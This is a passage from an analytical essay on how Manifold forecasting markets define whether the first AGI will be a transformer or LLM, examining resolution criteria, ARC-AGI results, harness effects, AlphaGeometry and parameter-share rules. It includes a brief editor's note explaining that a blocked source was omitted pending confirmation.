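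The clause would often fail to give an answer for existing hybrids, because their developers' descriptions don't clearly match either half of it. NVIDIA calls its models "hybrid Mamba-Transformer", which names both sides. Qwen advertises "Hybrid Attention" and an innovative architecture. Kimi's model card for K3 has the heading "New Architecture" but lists KDA among the model's attention layers. In the launch announcement, Kimi described KDA and attention residuals as "architectural updates", which sounds more like a revision than a replacement.

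Other companies' labels can conflict with the developer's. Vercel sells access to Qwen3-Next, and its page *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct* calls the model a "hybrid Transformer-Mamba model" and then describes Gated DeltaNet as a linear attention mechanism. The market's criteria refer only to the developers' description, so Vercel's label should not count. But if a developer had said nothing, a judge might be tempted to rely on such pages.

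The market's resolution could also depend on a product's name. The T in GPT stands for "transformer". If OpenAI released the first AGI as GPT-8 and kept its architecture secret, a trader could argue that the company had called it a transformer in the name. That would be weak evidence about the network, since a company can keep a valuable brand after the underlying technology has changed. But it might be the only statement available, and a creator could reasonably resolve the market Yes under the criteria because of it.

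If the developer never describes the design, the default doesn't settle the question. The question's creator could wait for a leak, a research paper or an employee's remark, or judge from circumstantial evidence, such as how the model's price rises with the length of the text. Pricing is weak evidence, because companies set prices for many reasons.

### How much of the 44% depends on the wording

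Traders have to price these uncertainties as well as the technology. Suppose a trader gives a 30% chance that standard attention will do most of the mixing in the first AGI, a 50% chance that it will be a hybrid like Qwen3-Next or Kimi K3, and a 20% chance that it will use no attention of any kind. A YES share is worth 0.80 mana to this trader if linear recurrent layers count as attention, and 0.30 if they don't. If the trader sees a 28% chance that they will count, the share is worth 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.44 mana.

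This trader is 80% confident that the first AGI will contain standard attention layers and would still accept the February price of 0.44. Another trader might be certain that every hybrid will count but see a 56% chance that an entirely different design will reach AGI first. That trader should also be willing to pay 0.44, even though the two have very different views of the future of AI.

Traders' reasons are unknown, and most may never have considered whether Gated DeltaNet is a kind of attention. The February price also predates the release of Kimi K3. If hybrids continue to spread, the creator could make the price much more informative by adding a sentence on whether layers with a fixed-size recurrent state count as linear attention. Without that sentence, a fall in the price could mean that traders expect attention to disappear, or only that they expect the question to be judged more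 strictly.

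## Are large language models enough? Questions about current methods

Several Manifold markets are about whether developers can reach AGI with existing methods or must first find new ones. Question writers have to define the existing methods, which have changed while the markets were open. By 2026, people used "large language model" for systems that did much more than the text predictors of 2020.

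### How the meaning of "LLM" widened

In 2020, language models learned almost entirely by predicting the next token of existing text. A perfect model of this kind would estimate what people are likely to write, including their mistakes.

Developers then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. They also attached vision encoders, which turn an image into lists of numbers that the model can process much like tokens. Later they trained models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

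After RLVR, a model still produces one token at a time from the same layers, but its probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write. Suppose a model solves a type of equation by a familiar method 90% of the time and by an unusual one 10% of the time. The familiar method is right 20% of the time, and the unusual one is always right. If people also choose the familiar method 90% of the time, a text predictor should keep these proportions. But if RLVR gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.28. The unusual method earns 0.72 more than the average and the familiar one 0.08 less, so training shifts the model towards the unusual method.

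Experts disagree about whether the result is a new kind of system. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, OpenAI described its September 2024 reasoning model, o1, as an entirely new paradigm for scaling AI rather than just another LLM. ARC Prize's own review of its 2025 competition ranked reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" (ARC Prize, 2025). Karpathy seems to see more continuity, since he treats RLVR as a further stage in training an LLM.

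The first results were inconclusive. An early version of o1 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on ARC Prize's test, but only about as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such reasoning training. ARC Prize nevertheless called o1 the biggest genuine improvement in generalisation in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019. A few months later, o3-preview achieved a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* takes that score as the end of progress towards AGI solely through larger pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

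Whether reinforcement learning affects a forecaster's answer depends on the term the question uses. A transformer trained with reinforcement learning is still a transformer, because the training doesn't change the network's architecture. But reinforcement learning does make "scaling" a poor description of recent progress, if scaling means a larger network and more text. "LLM" is an intermediate case because the name originally described both a kind of network, which reinforcement learning keeps, and what developers trained it to do, which reinforcement learning changes.

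### A question about AGI that became a question about a score

Manifold's question *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?* has a web address that still contains part of an older question, on whether scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

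One commenter objected that a system scoring 60% would not be AGI in any meaningful sense, because humans can score 100% and a system might do well on this benchmark while being useless at other tasks. The commenter proposed renaming the question. The current title does what the commenter wanted, so a Yes is now a claim about one test, which is much easier to defend than a claim about AGI.

The creator, a user called lumi, requires a "plain transformer model" to reach 60% by 2030, using any amount of computing power. The model must follow the "transformer recipe" common between 2023 and 2025. The recipe includes RLHF, a variant of RLHF in which an AI does the rating, chain of thought, document retrieval and vision encoders. Any specialised component must consist of ordinary transformer blocks. Tree search, hand-written symbolic logic and other new "inductive biases" (built-in assumptions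 that steer a system towards certain solutions) disqualify a model.

A trader asked whether the recipe also included RLVR, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO and GRPO), and training data generated by other models. In October 2025 lumi allowed all of these, as long as the final model follows the common recipe. Allowing reinforcement learning was the natural choice, since laboratories were using it widely by then. But it changed the claim for any trader who had bought shares thinking that "scaling" meant doing the same thing at a larger size.

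The ruling on data leaves a larger loophole. Suppose a laboratory builds a program that searches through millions of possible rules for each puzzle and solves 80% of them. The program doesn't qualify, because it relies on search. The laboratory then uses it to write worked solutions to 100,000 new puzzles, and trains an ordinary transformer on them until the transformer scores 65%. The transformer would meet the criteria, even though it learned its method from a system they exclude. A sceptic could fairly say that scaling a transformer had not been enough to discover the method.

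Trading was thin at first. One purchase of 110 mana moved the price from 48% to 81%, which implies a pool of about 200 shares under the simplest version of Manifold's formula, ignoring limit orders. The price was 66% with 18 traders in Manifold's copy of 24 November 2025, and 69% with 19 traders in the copy of 6 December. By 23 February 2026 it had reached 98% with 25 traders.

Scores on the benchmark had risen quickly in between. One commenter posted ARC Prize's announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro had set a record of 54.2%, at $15.72 per task. In February the creator of Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, far above lumi's threshold.

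lumi's market was nevertheless still open on 23 February, and no later copy shows how it settled. A high score is only one of the conditions. A reputable organisation with no ties to the developer must verify the result, unless anyone can rerun it. The criteria also specify the evaluation set "as published" when the market opened, but ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private, and a score on private puzzles isn't literally a score on the published set.

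The hardest condition to check is that the model be a plain transformer, because Google has not published Deep Think's design. If the system explores several lines of reasoning and chooses among them, lumi would have to decide whether it is a transformer with a long chain of thought or a form of tree search. The 98% price could reflect traders' confidence that Deep Think would pass, or that some openly published transformer would reach 60% in the nearly four years that remained.

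Unlike lumi's criteria, the 90% market also covers scaffolds, meaning software that runs a model and gives it tools. Its creator allows general-purpose scaffolds such as Claude Code, but not ones built specifically for ARC-AGI. ARC Prize reported that competitors in 2025 were making progress with "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution. A model can do this within its own chain of thought, which lumi's list clearly allows, or an outside program can run the loop, which the list neither clearly allows nor rules out.

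### How large a change is a "tweak"?

Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* stood at 19% with 27 traders in a copy dated 9 May 2026. The title suggests minor adjustments, but the criteria require only an AI "based on the current LLM framework". A developer could change a great deal and still start from that framework, so a trader who read only the title would probably bid too low.

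The market lists three conditions for resolving Yes. The AI must perform diverse tasks in several fields without training for each one. Its common sense, reasoning and problem-solving must be comparable to an average adult's. It must also pass a recognised AGI benchmark, such as a general Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person through conversation. The criteria do not specify whether a system must meet all three, though that is the natural reading.

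The three conditions for No look more like alternatives. The market can resolve No if passing an AGI benchmark requires a model or technology outside the LLM framework, if a breakthrough clearly separate from LLMs leads to AGI, or if the AI community agrees that refining existing models cannot produce AGI. The third condition could resolve the market before anyone builds an AGI.

The conditions for Yes and No could both be met, giving the creator grounds for either answer. Suppose a chatbot passes a demanding Turing test in 2028, reasons about as well as an average adult, and copes with unfamiliar tasks. Most AI researchers might still agree that it isn't an AGI because it can't learn a new job over several months, and that fixing this will take a fundamentally different approach.

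Under the market's rules, a system can use other models for images, sound and the like and still qualify, provided that decisions and problem-solving go through the LLM. An LLM that sends a request to a separate image generator therefore qualifies, but a robot whose LLM only describes another network's plans does not. The creator also promises to extend the current 2030 closing date as needed, so the market should not resolve No just because AGI hasn't arrived by then.

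Manifold's market on whether transformers are "the last technology" comes from a dispute between Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. After leaving OpenAI, Tworek said transformers were "pretty clearly not" the last technology. Hassabis thinks AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning or better memory. He disagrees that LLMs are a dead end, because he expects large foundation models (general-purpose models trained on very broad data) to be a key component of the final system.

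Hassabis's view fits the 50% option, that breakthroughs will build on transformers. The 19% on tweaking lies between the 7% that the "last technology" market gives to transformers sufficing through scale and the 57% it gives to the two transformer options together. The prices are compatible if about a quarter of the breakthroughs in the 50% option would count as tweaks, since 7 + 0.24 × 50 is 19. The wording alone could therefore account for the difference between the prices, though the two groups of traders are small and may have had quite different things in mind.

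The options also overlap. The market lists JEPA as an example of a full change of paradigm. JEPA is a family of methods, associated with Yann LeCun, in which a network learns to predict an abstract description of the missing part of an image or video rather than every detail. Researchers have built such systems with transformer layers. If one of them became the first AGI, it would be a transformer trained under a new paradigm, so both the 38% option and the 50% option could arguably apply.

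The detailed criteria offer little help. Manifold marks them as AI-generated and gives them "low weight", and they describe a Yes or No question although the market has four options. The criteria rely on published research and on statements from leading AI researchers about which technologies AGI required. Tworek and Hassabis already describe the remaining work in different terms, and they might still disagree about which additions were essential after AGI is built.

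### Three ways to define "current methods"

One remedy is to compare the first AGI with the systems of a fixed date, as Carlini's question does with the language models of 2024, so that the meaning of "current" doesn't change every year. The choice of date still matters a good deal. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought would count as an innovation if the date were January 2024, before o1, but as an existing method if it were December 2024, after o1. A fixed date also doesn't determine how much a later system may differ from the reference systems and still count as the same kind of AI.

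lumi combines a fixed period with a list of permitted changes. The list gives quick answers about anything it mentions, and the tweaking market's looser wording leaves several of the same cases open.

| Change to a 2023 language model | lumi's 60% market | The tweaking market |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Allowed | Probably a tweak |
| A separate component for images | Allowed if built from transformer blocks | Allowed if the LLM makes the decisions |
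| Tree search over possible answers | Not allowed | Unclear |
| State-space layers in place of most attention | Not allowed | Unclear |
| Updating the model's weights while people use it | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row shows the weakness of a list. lumi named the changes that people were discussing in 2025, but the most important change before AGI may be one that nobody thought to include. The creator would then have to rule on it after traders had staked mana on their own readings.

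A third possibility is to leave the decision to a later vote. Voters would know how the first AGI worked and could judge the change that mattered. But they would also apply the vocabulary of their own time, so if people in 2035 call every conversational AI an "LLM", they may vote Yes for a system that shares little with the models of 2025.

Voters who hold shares would also have a reason to vote for their own side. Suppose 50 people vote, of whom 20 own YES shares, 10 own NO shares and 20 own neither. If all the owners vote for the side they hold, YES needs only six of the 20 neutral votes for a majority, while NO needs 16. A panel whose members could not trade would avoid this, and could use a dated list for the easy cases and its own judgement for the rest.

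### Would a new paradigm mean a long wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that AGI is not necessarily far away even if current methods are unlikely to produce it. He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI, and asks how different their successor would have to be.

Alexander compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, multi-layer ones from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010, transformers from 2017, RLHF from 2022 and chain of thought from 2024. An AGI that is not an LLM would still branch off from this tree somewhere. He thinks it would very likely be a neural network, since the brain is one, and would probably use deep learning. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning without being LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of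 deep learning with something else. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Alexander, Marcus answered the title question "Probably so".

Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, which holds that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he describes this as the default assumption under true ignorance. Transformers arrived nine years ago, so an advance of similar size should take about nine more years, and one as large as deep learning should take about 16.

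He also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be much shorter, at most about three years for an advance like the transformer and five for one like deep learning. These figures follow if the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between one breakthrough and the next, which means a 25% chance that more than three-quarters of the gap has passed. Three years remain if the nine years since the transformer are three-quarters of the gap, and a little over five remain if the 16 years since deep learning are.

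The same calculation gives a 25% chance that less than a quarter of the wait is over. In that case, at least 27 more years remain before an advance like the transformer, and at least 48 before one like deep learning. Alexander mentions the heavy tail of long waits, but he draws his conclusion from the short ones. His argument works well against someone who is certain that a new paradigm is decades away, but it does not show that a long wait is improbable.

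The estimate also depends on which past advances count. If ARC Prize is right that reasoning systems were as important as the invention of LLMs, the last advance of that size came only two years ago. Lindy's Law then gives an even chance of another within two years, and a 25% chance within eight months. Counting o1 as a new paradigm rather than a tweak can therefore shorten the predicted wait by a factor of more than four, even if nobody changes their view of what AGI needs.

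Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's Law suggests. The easiest discoveries may be gone, but he argues that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this, and that AI itself will increasingly help. He treats the law's estimate as a "useful upper bound". That seems too strong, because having more researchers is a reason to lower the estimate but doesn't rule out an unusually hard problem.

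Alexander also answers the objection that a new idea would need years of development after its discovery. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to building up computing power, which laboratories now have. If somebody found a new paradigm in 2030, a willing laboratory could quickly train it at large scale. This assumes that the new design runs well on existing chips. In his bet with Jonathan Frankle, Sasha Rush worried that hardware made for transformers puts other designs at a disadvantage.

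Alexander's last argument is that while larger LLMs keep improving, leading laboratories have little reason to risk money on anything else. If the gains stopped, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would continue from where it left off. If he is right, the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not LLMs can reach AGI.

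The incentives are plausible, but the estimate of a few months is a guess. Laboratories that had neglected other approaches for years might have only small, untested prototypes when they needed them. A replacement must also solve the problem that stopped the old method, and even with many proposals, none may do so.

### The case that something basic is missing

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks LLMs lack "real" continual learning, which he says requires a system to keep changing its weights. People's brains change physically as they learn on the job, but an LLM's weights normally stay fixed after its release. An LLM can use new information in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but this doesn't change its weights. Byrnes argues that an LLM cannot acquire a substitute for continual learning by imitating people who learn.

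Byrnes illustrates the argument with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. He predicts that if developers removed all linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject into its context window, the model could not answer hard new questions or develop the subject further. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model has to work through all these steps in a single pass through its layers, then start again with the same weights for the next token.

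He thinks writing notes would not help the model much, because the notes are only more text that it has to understand from scratch. A student, by contrast, could spend weeks on the first chapter and find the second easier, because her brain would have changed.

The main reply is that notes can carry the results of earlier thinking. A model might use all its layers to work out what a matrix does and then write a plain explanation. On the next pass, the early layers can read that explanation, leaving the later layers free to work on eigenvectors. Transformers also store keys and values for earlier tokens, so they keep some of the work done in reading those tokens. Reinforcement learning could reward useful notes. The researcher who made this case to Byrnes conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought that further scaling could plausibly produce it.

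Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment, so both sides argue from weaker evidence. *When Memories Get Good* reports that newer models use saved notes more sensibly. For example, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that such improvements will make a practical form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. This evidence supports the claim that notes can help a model with ordinary work, but remembering a client's preferences is much easier than mastering an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

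*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is closer to Byrnes's view on the value of changing weights. It suggests that learning from context probably recombines ideas a model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones. At the time of writing, no leading model could learn by changing its weights after release, though researchers had begun to explore methods for this.

Byrnes accepts that a program that repeatedly collected an LLM's experience and retrained its weights would count as real continual learning. He doubts that such a closed loop could produce useful new concepts, but treats that as a separate question. His argument is therefore compatible with an AGI whose network is an ordinary transformer, as long as something outside the network keeps changing its weights.

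If such a system became the first AGI, lumi's definition of a plain transformer might well cover it, because the layers would be the same and the training methods could be too. On the market about "the last technology", the option for breakthroughs that build on transformers would be the natural choice, since Hassabis's examples include continual learning. The tweaking market could resolve either way. The system would be based on the LLM framework, but if researchers had spent years finding a learning rule that worked, many of them would object to calling it a tweak.

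---

**This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.** I left out Isaac King's market, "Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?", which was meant to be the main case. The tool blocked its live page and returned an instruction not to look for it under another address. The researcher asked you to confirm that the five copies (S1–S5) may be cited, and I have seen no answer. The price series and the objection that the market can hardly resolve No are missing as a result. If you confirm, the case can go in after the first subsection.

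## Systems built from several parts: counting the language model's share

The first AGI may be several programs working together. A laboratory might combine an LLM with a planner, a memory store, or a world model (a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action). Anyone who asks whether such a system is an LLM needs a rule for how much of it must be one. The Manifold user ThanhDo set the threshold at 75% of the system's parameters. That share is easy to calculate, but a part's size can be a very poor guide to how much it contributes.

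### The 75% market

ThanhDo's Manifold market *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters* concerns the most capable publicly known general-purpose AI on 31 December 2029. The price was 47% in a copy from 10 July 2025 and 50% in one from 13 September, the latest copy that shows a price. Only six people had traded by either date, and total trading grew by 20 mana between them, so one small bet could explain the rise.

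For this market, an LLM is a model whose architecture is "based primarily on transformers" and whose main pre-training objective is next-token prediction. Reasoning models qualify because their reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. A Mamba or RWKV network distilled from an LLM doesn't qualify, even if it learned only from a transformer. The definition sets no threshold for networks that mix attention with other layers, so models like Kimi K3 are hard to classify here too.

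The top system is either the one with the best documented performance across many domains on recognised AGI or multitask benchmarks, or one considered "top-tier" by consensus. These two criteria could favour different systems, and several systems could be top-tier at once.

The criteria also define a "backbone", the neural components that provide broad reasoning and general knowledge, but one trader pointed out that ThanhDo never uses the term again. The 75% requirement covers all neural modules and explicitly mentions vision. If a system combines an LLM with 100 billion parameters and an image network with 50 billion, the LLM's share is therefore 67% and the answer is No. If the requirement applied only to the backbone, the same system would probably pass, because the image network does not supply general knowledge.

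The same trader asked what counts as general AI, since YouTube's video recommender might have far more trainable parameters than any LLM. A recommender is surely too narrow to be the top general AI. But if an AI assistant used one as a component, the recommender's parameters could far outnumber the LLM's, even if the assistant relied on the LLM for all its reasoning.

### Counting the weights

To apply the rule, a judge divides the number of trainable weights in the LLM by the total number that the system loads into memory when it runs at full capability. Suppose a system consists of a 100-billion-parameter LLM and a symbolic solver, a program that applies hand-written rules of logic. The solver has no trainable weights, so the LLM's share is 100%. If the developers replace the solver with a 50-billion-parameter world model that isn't an LLM, the share falls to 100/150, or 67%, and the market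 resolves No.

In the first system, the solver could do nearly all the work without changing the result. Using a database wouldn't change it either. The criteria explicitly ignore databases, so an LLM that looked up every fact it used would still count as 100% of its system.

The 67% is the LLM's share of the second system's parameters, so it doesn't show how much the world model contributes to the system's performance. The developers could raise the share to exactly 75% (150/200), enough for a Yes, by using a 150-billion-parameter LLM instead, even if it performed no better. They might also get a Yes by running two copies of the original LLM, which would make the share 80% (200/250) if both count. Under the criteria, the judge combines the weights of multiple LLM agents, but the criteria don't specify whether identical copies count twice.

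ThanhDo ruled that all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model that could be active count, not just those in use, which favours LLMs. For example, an LLM might have a trillion parameters and use 50 billion for each token, alongside another network that uses all of its 200 billion at every step. The LLM's share would be 1,000/1,200, or 83%, under this ruling, compared with 50/250, or 20%, if only the parameters in use counted.

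The criteria also cover an LLM that controls another core, such as a physics simulator. The market resolves No if the core's neural weights exceed 25% of the total. The physics simulator is a strange example because an ordinary one consists of equations and has no neural weights, so the LLM would still have 100% of the total. A neural network that learned to predict the same physics could exceed the 25% limit and make the market resolve No.

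Secrecy may affect the outcome more than any of this. If nobody can establish a leaked system's parameter count, the question resolves No, because Yes requires proof. ThanhDo probably meant the same rule to apply to a commercial product whose developer keeps the count secret, although the criteria could also be read as excluding that product and using the best system with published details instead. On the first reading, a trader who is 90% sure that LLMs will hold three-quarters of the weights, but sees only a 55% chance that anyone can prove it, should value a YES share at 0.90 × 0.55, or about 0.50 mana, which matches the September price even though this trader is very confident in LLMs.

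### AlphaGeometry: all of the weights, part of the work

AlphaGeometry is a good test of the rule because its developers measured what its parts contribute. It only proves theorems in plane geometry, so it is far too narrow to be a candidate for AGI. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which combines a symbolic engine with a small transformer language model of 151 million parameters.

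The engine starts by deducing everything it can from the problem's premises. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine tries again. For example, the problem might be to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC. The model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then show that the three sides of triangle ABD equal the corresponding sides of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal.

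Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Under the 75% rule, the language model's share of AlphaGeometry is 100%. Yet the engine can solve 14 of the 25 problems before the language model suggests anything. The engine also produced the 100 million theorems and proofs on which Trinh and colleagues trained the language model.

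Trinh and colleagues didn't report how their language model did without the engine. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports this for the successor system, which used several larger language models based on Google's Gemini. The full system solved 42 of 50 problems, and the engine alone solved 16. Without further tuning, the language models could not write complete proofs, although most of the individual steps they wrote were valid. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes them as "quite capable" of generating full proofs, which seems too generous.

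The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit between two parts by adding them in each possible order and averaging what each contributes. If AlphaGeometry2's engine comes first, it solves 16 problems and the language models add 26. If the language models come first, they solve none and the engine adds all 42. The averages are 29 for the engine and 13 for the language models, so the language models get 31% of the credit, compared with all of it under the 75% rule.

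This calculation may undervalue the language models because it counts solved problems, with no extra weight for a step that few people would have thought of. Choosing the extra point is the inventive step in many of these proofs, and the geometry experts whom Chervonyi and colleagues consulted saw superhuman creativity in some of the choices.

But later work suggests that a language model was not essential even for that step. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system with no neural network. When it added points at random, it solved 25 of the 30 problems that Trinh and colleagues had used. It solved 28 when it favoured points with useful properties, such as those where three lines meet. Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, which would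 leave it with 24, one fewer than their system solved with random points.

Duan and colleagues also improved the engine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the language model. Their engine ran about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's could not. AlphaGeometry2, which also had a better engine, solved all 30 problems with its language models. Learned suggestions may therefore still help on the hardest problems, but on this test other methods could replace most of what the original language model added.

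The 75% rule works poorly here. In one system, the language model holds 100% of the weights. Another system scores at least as high but has no weights to count, so the language model's share would be zero divided by zero. A judge would have to answer No for the second system simply because it contains no LLM.

### One model with two scores

AlphaGeometry's engine can solve problems by itself. The scaffold around a modern LLM, also called a harness, usually can't, but it can still greatly affect what the LLM achieves, partly by determining what information carries over from one request to the next.

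GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how large the difference can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on a set of unfamiliar games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

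The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the context window.

The adapter affected Astra's scores more than the reasoning setting did. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

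OpenAI had described the likely reason two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded an earlier model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly.

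If an AGI test required 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would pass with one harness and fail with the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that an "assembled system" scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. That distinction is too sharp, because any OpenAI customer can use the documented features that the adapter relies on. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. This is a reasonable demand, since deciding what to write down is arguably part of intelligence. But the Standard harness tests whether a model can manage with one kind of memory when its developers trained it to use another.

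Even ARC Prize did not always distinguish the model from the system. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize noted that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, and called it "the best model we've ever tested". Astra reached 96% using the adapter, so the result is for the model and its harness together. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was an AGI, with or without the adapter.

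The 75% rule gives the same result for both harnesses, because neither appears to have neural weights of its own. That is the right result for a question about what the first AGI is made of, since preserving a model's thoughts doesn't turn it into a different kind of AI. The harness matters much more for a question about whether LLMs are enough for AGI, because whoever resolves it has to decide whether an LLM that needs a special memory system is enough by itself.

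Traders had already argued about this on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* (22 traders in a copy from May 2026). The creator was inclined to count only a relatively "plain" LLM, fearing that the market would otherwise depend on which laboratory first submitted a harness built for the benchmark. One trader replied that nobody could define scaffolding objectively and that the market should credit whichever laboratory made the underlying model. These rules can produce different winners. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that let Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 clear every level, up from a score of 30.2%. If ARC Prize had verified such a result first, the market could have resolved to Anthropic for the model, to "Other" for Nvidia's harness, or to neither.

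The boundary is even less clear when a model builds its own tools. A third harness let Astra run code, and Astra wrote search programs for particular games, including one for mazes and another for avoiding patrols. If a human engineer had added these programs, the result would have been a composite system. But the LLM wrote them during the game, so the search should count as the LLM's work even though it ran outside the network. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

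### Judging only the main reasoner

In Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer, by contrast, only the model responsible for most of the system's "reasoning and planning capabilities" counts if the system has several models. The market's creator decides after consulting "credible technical sources".

This rule is closer to what most people want to know. Suppose a 900-billion-parameter LLM talks to users, while a 100-billion-parameter network of another kind makes all the plans. The LLM passes the 75% rule because it has 90% of the weights, but the planner is the main reasoner. The table compares the two rules on this system and the earlier ones, assuming that every LLM is a transformer and that the world model and planner are not.

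| System | LLM's share of neural weights | Result under the 75% rule | Would the main reasoner be a transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-billion LLM with a symbolic solver | 100% | Yes | Yes, unless the solver counts as a model and does most of the reasoning |
| 100-billion LLM with a 50-billion world model | 67% | No | Yes, if the LLM does most of the planning |
| 900-billion LLM with a 100-billion planner | 90% | Yes | No |
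| AlphaGeometry | 100% | Yes | Unclear |

AlphaGeometry is an unclear case because its language model chooses which points to add, which resembles planning, while its symbolic engine makes the deductions, which is reasoning by any ordinary definition. The rule covers planning and reasoning together but doesn't specify how to weigh them. It also refers to a "model", and a judge could decide that a symbolic engine isn't one. The transformer would then be the only part counted, as it is when only neural weights count.

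The main difficulty is verifying which part of the system is the main reasoner. This requires running the system with different parts removed or replaced and comparing the results. The developer can do this, and so can outsiders if every part is public, but outsiders testing a secret system can change only the settings that the developer exposes. Parameter counts are easier to verify. Anyone can count the parameters if the weights are public, and even for a secret system the count is a single number that an employee could leak.

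ARC Prize was in that position with Astra. It could compare two harnesses, but it could not see the reasoning that the adapter preserved. If OpenAI had put a separate planner behind the same interface, ARC Prize could not have told from the scores which part made the plans. The creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?* faced a similar limit. That market excludes tree search when the model answers. It allows any training method because the creator thought that judging which methods were too advanced would require more public information about how laboratories train their best LLMs.

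The developer's employees would therefore be best placed to advise a market creator, but they may be bound to secrecy or have shares in the company. An outside evaluator with access to the whole system would be more credible, provided the developer let them publish at least their verdict.

Even a full set of tests might not identify one main reasoner, because the answer depends on the tasks. AlphaGeometry2's engine could solve 16 problems without the language models, but the other 26 that the full system solved required both. A judge who tested only the easier 16 would therefore name the engine as the main reasoner. The credit calculation also varies with the reasoning setting. For Astra and the adapter, using the Standard harness to represent the model alone, it gives the model 82% of the credit at the maximum setting but only 59% at the low one.

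A question writer could avoid the word "majority" by asking whether the LLM is sufficient to pass a named AGI test and whether it is necessary. It is sufficient if the system would still pass with only the LLM and a basic interface, and necessary if the system would fail with the LLM replaced by something simpler. If the test were solving 25 of the 30 olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry's language model would almost certainly be insufficient. Duan and colleagues' results with random points suggest that it would also be unnecessary, at least with a better engine.

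## Which system counts as the first AGI, and who decides

Questions about the first AGI's attention layers or parameter count can't be resolved until someone decides which system is the first AGI. Forecasting questions use a trigger, which is an event or linked question that determines which system counts. Two architecture questions with the same wording can resolve in opposite ways if their triggers differ.

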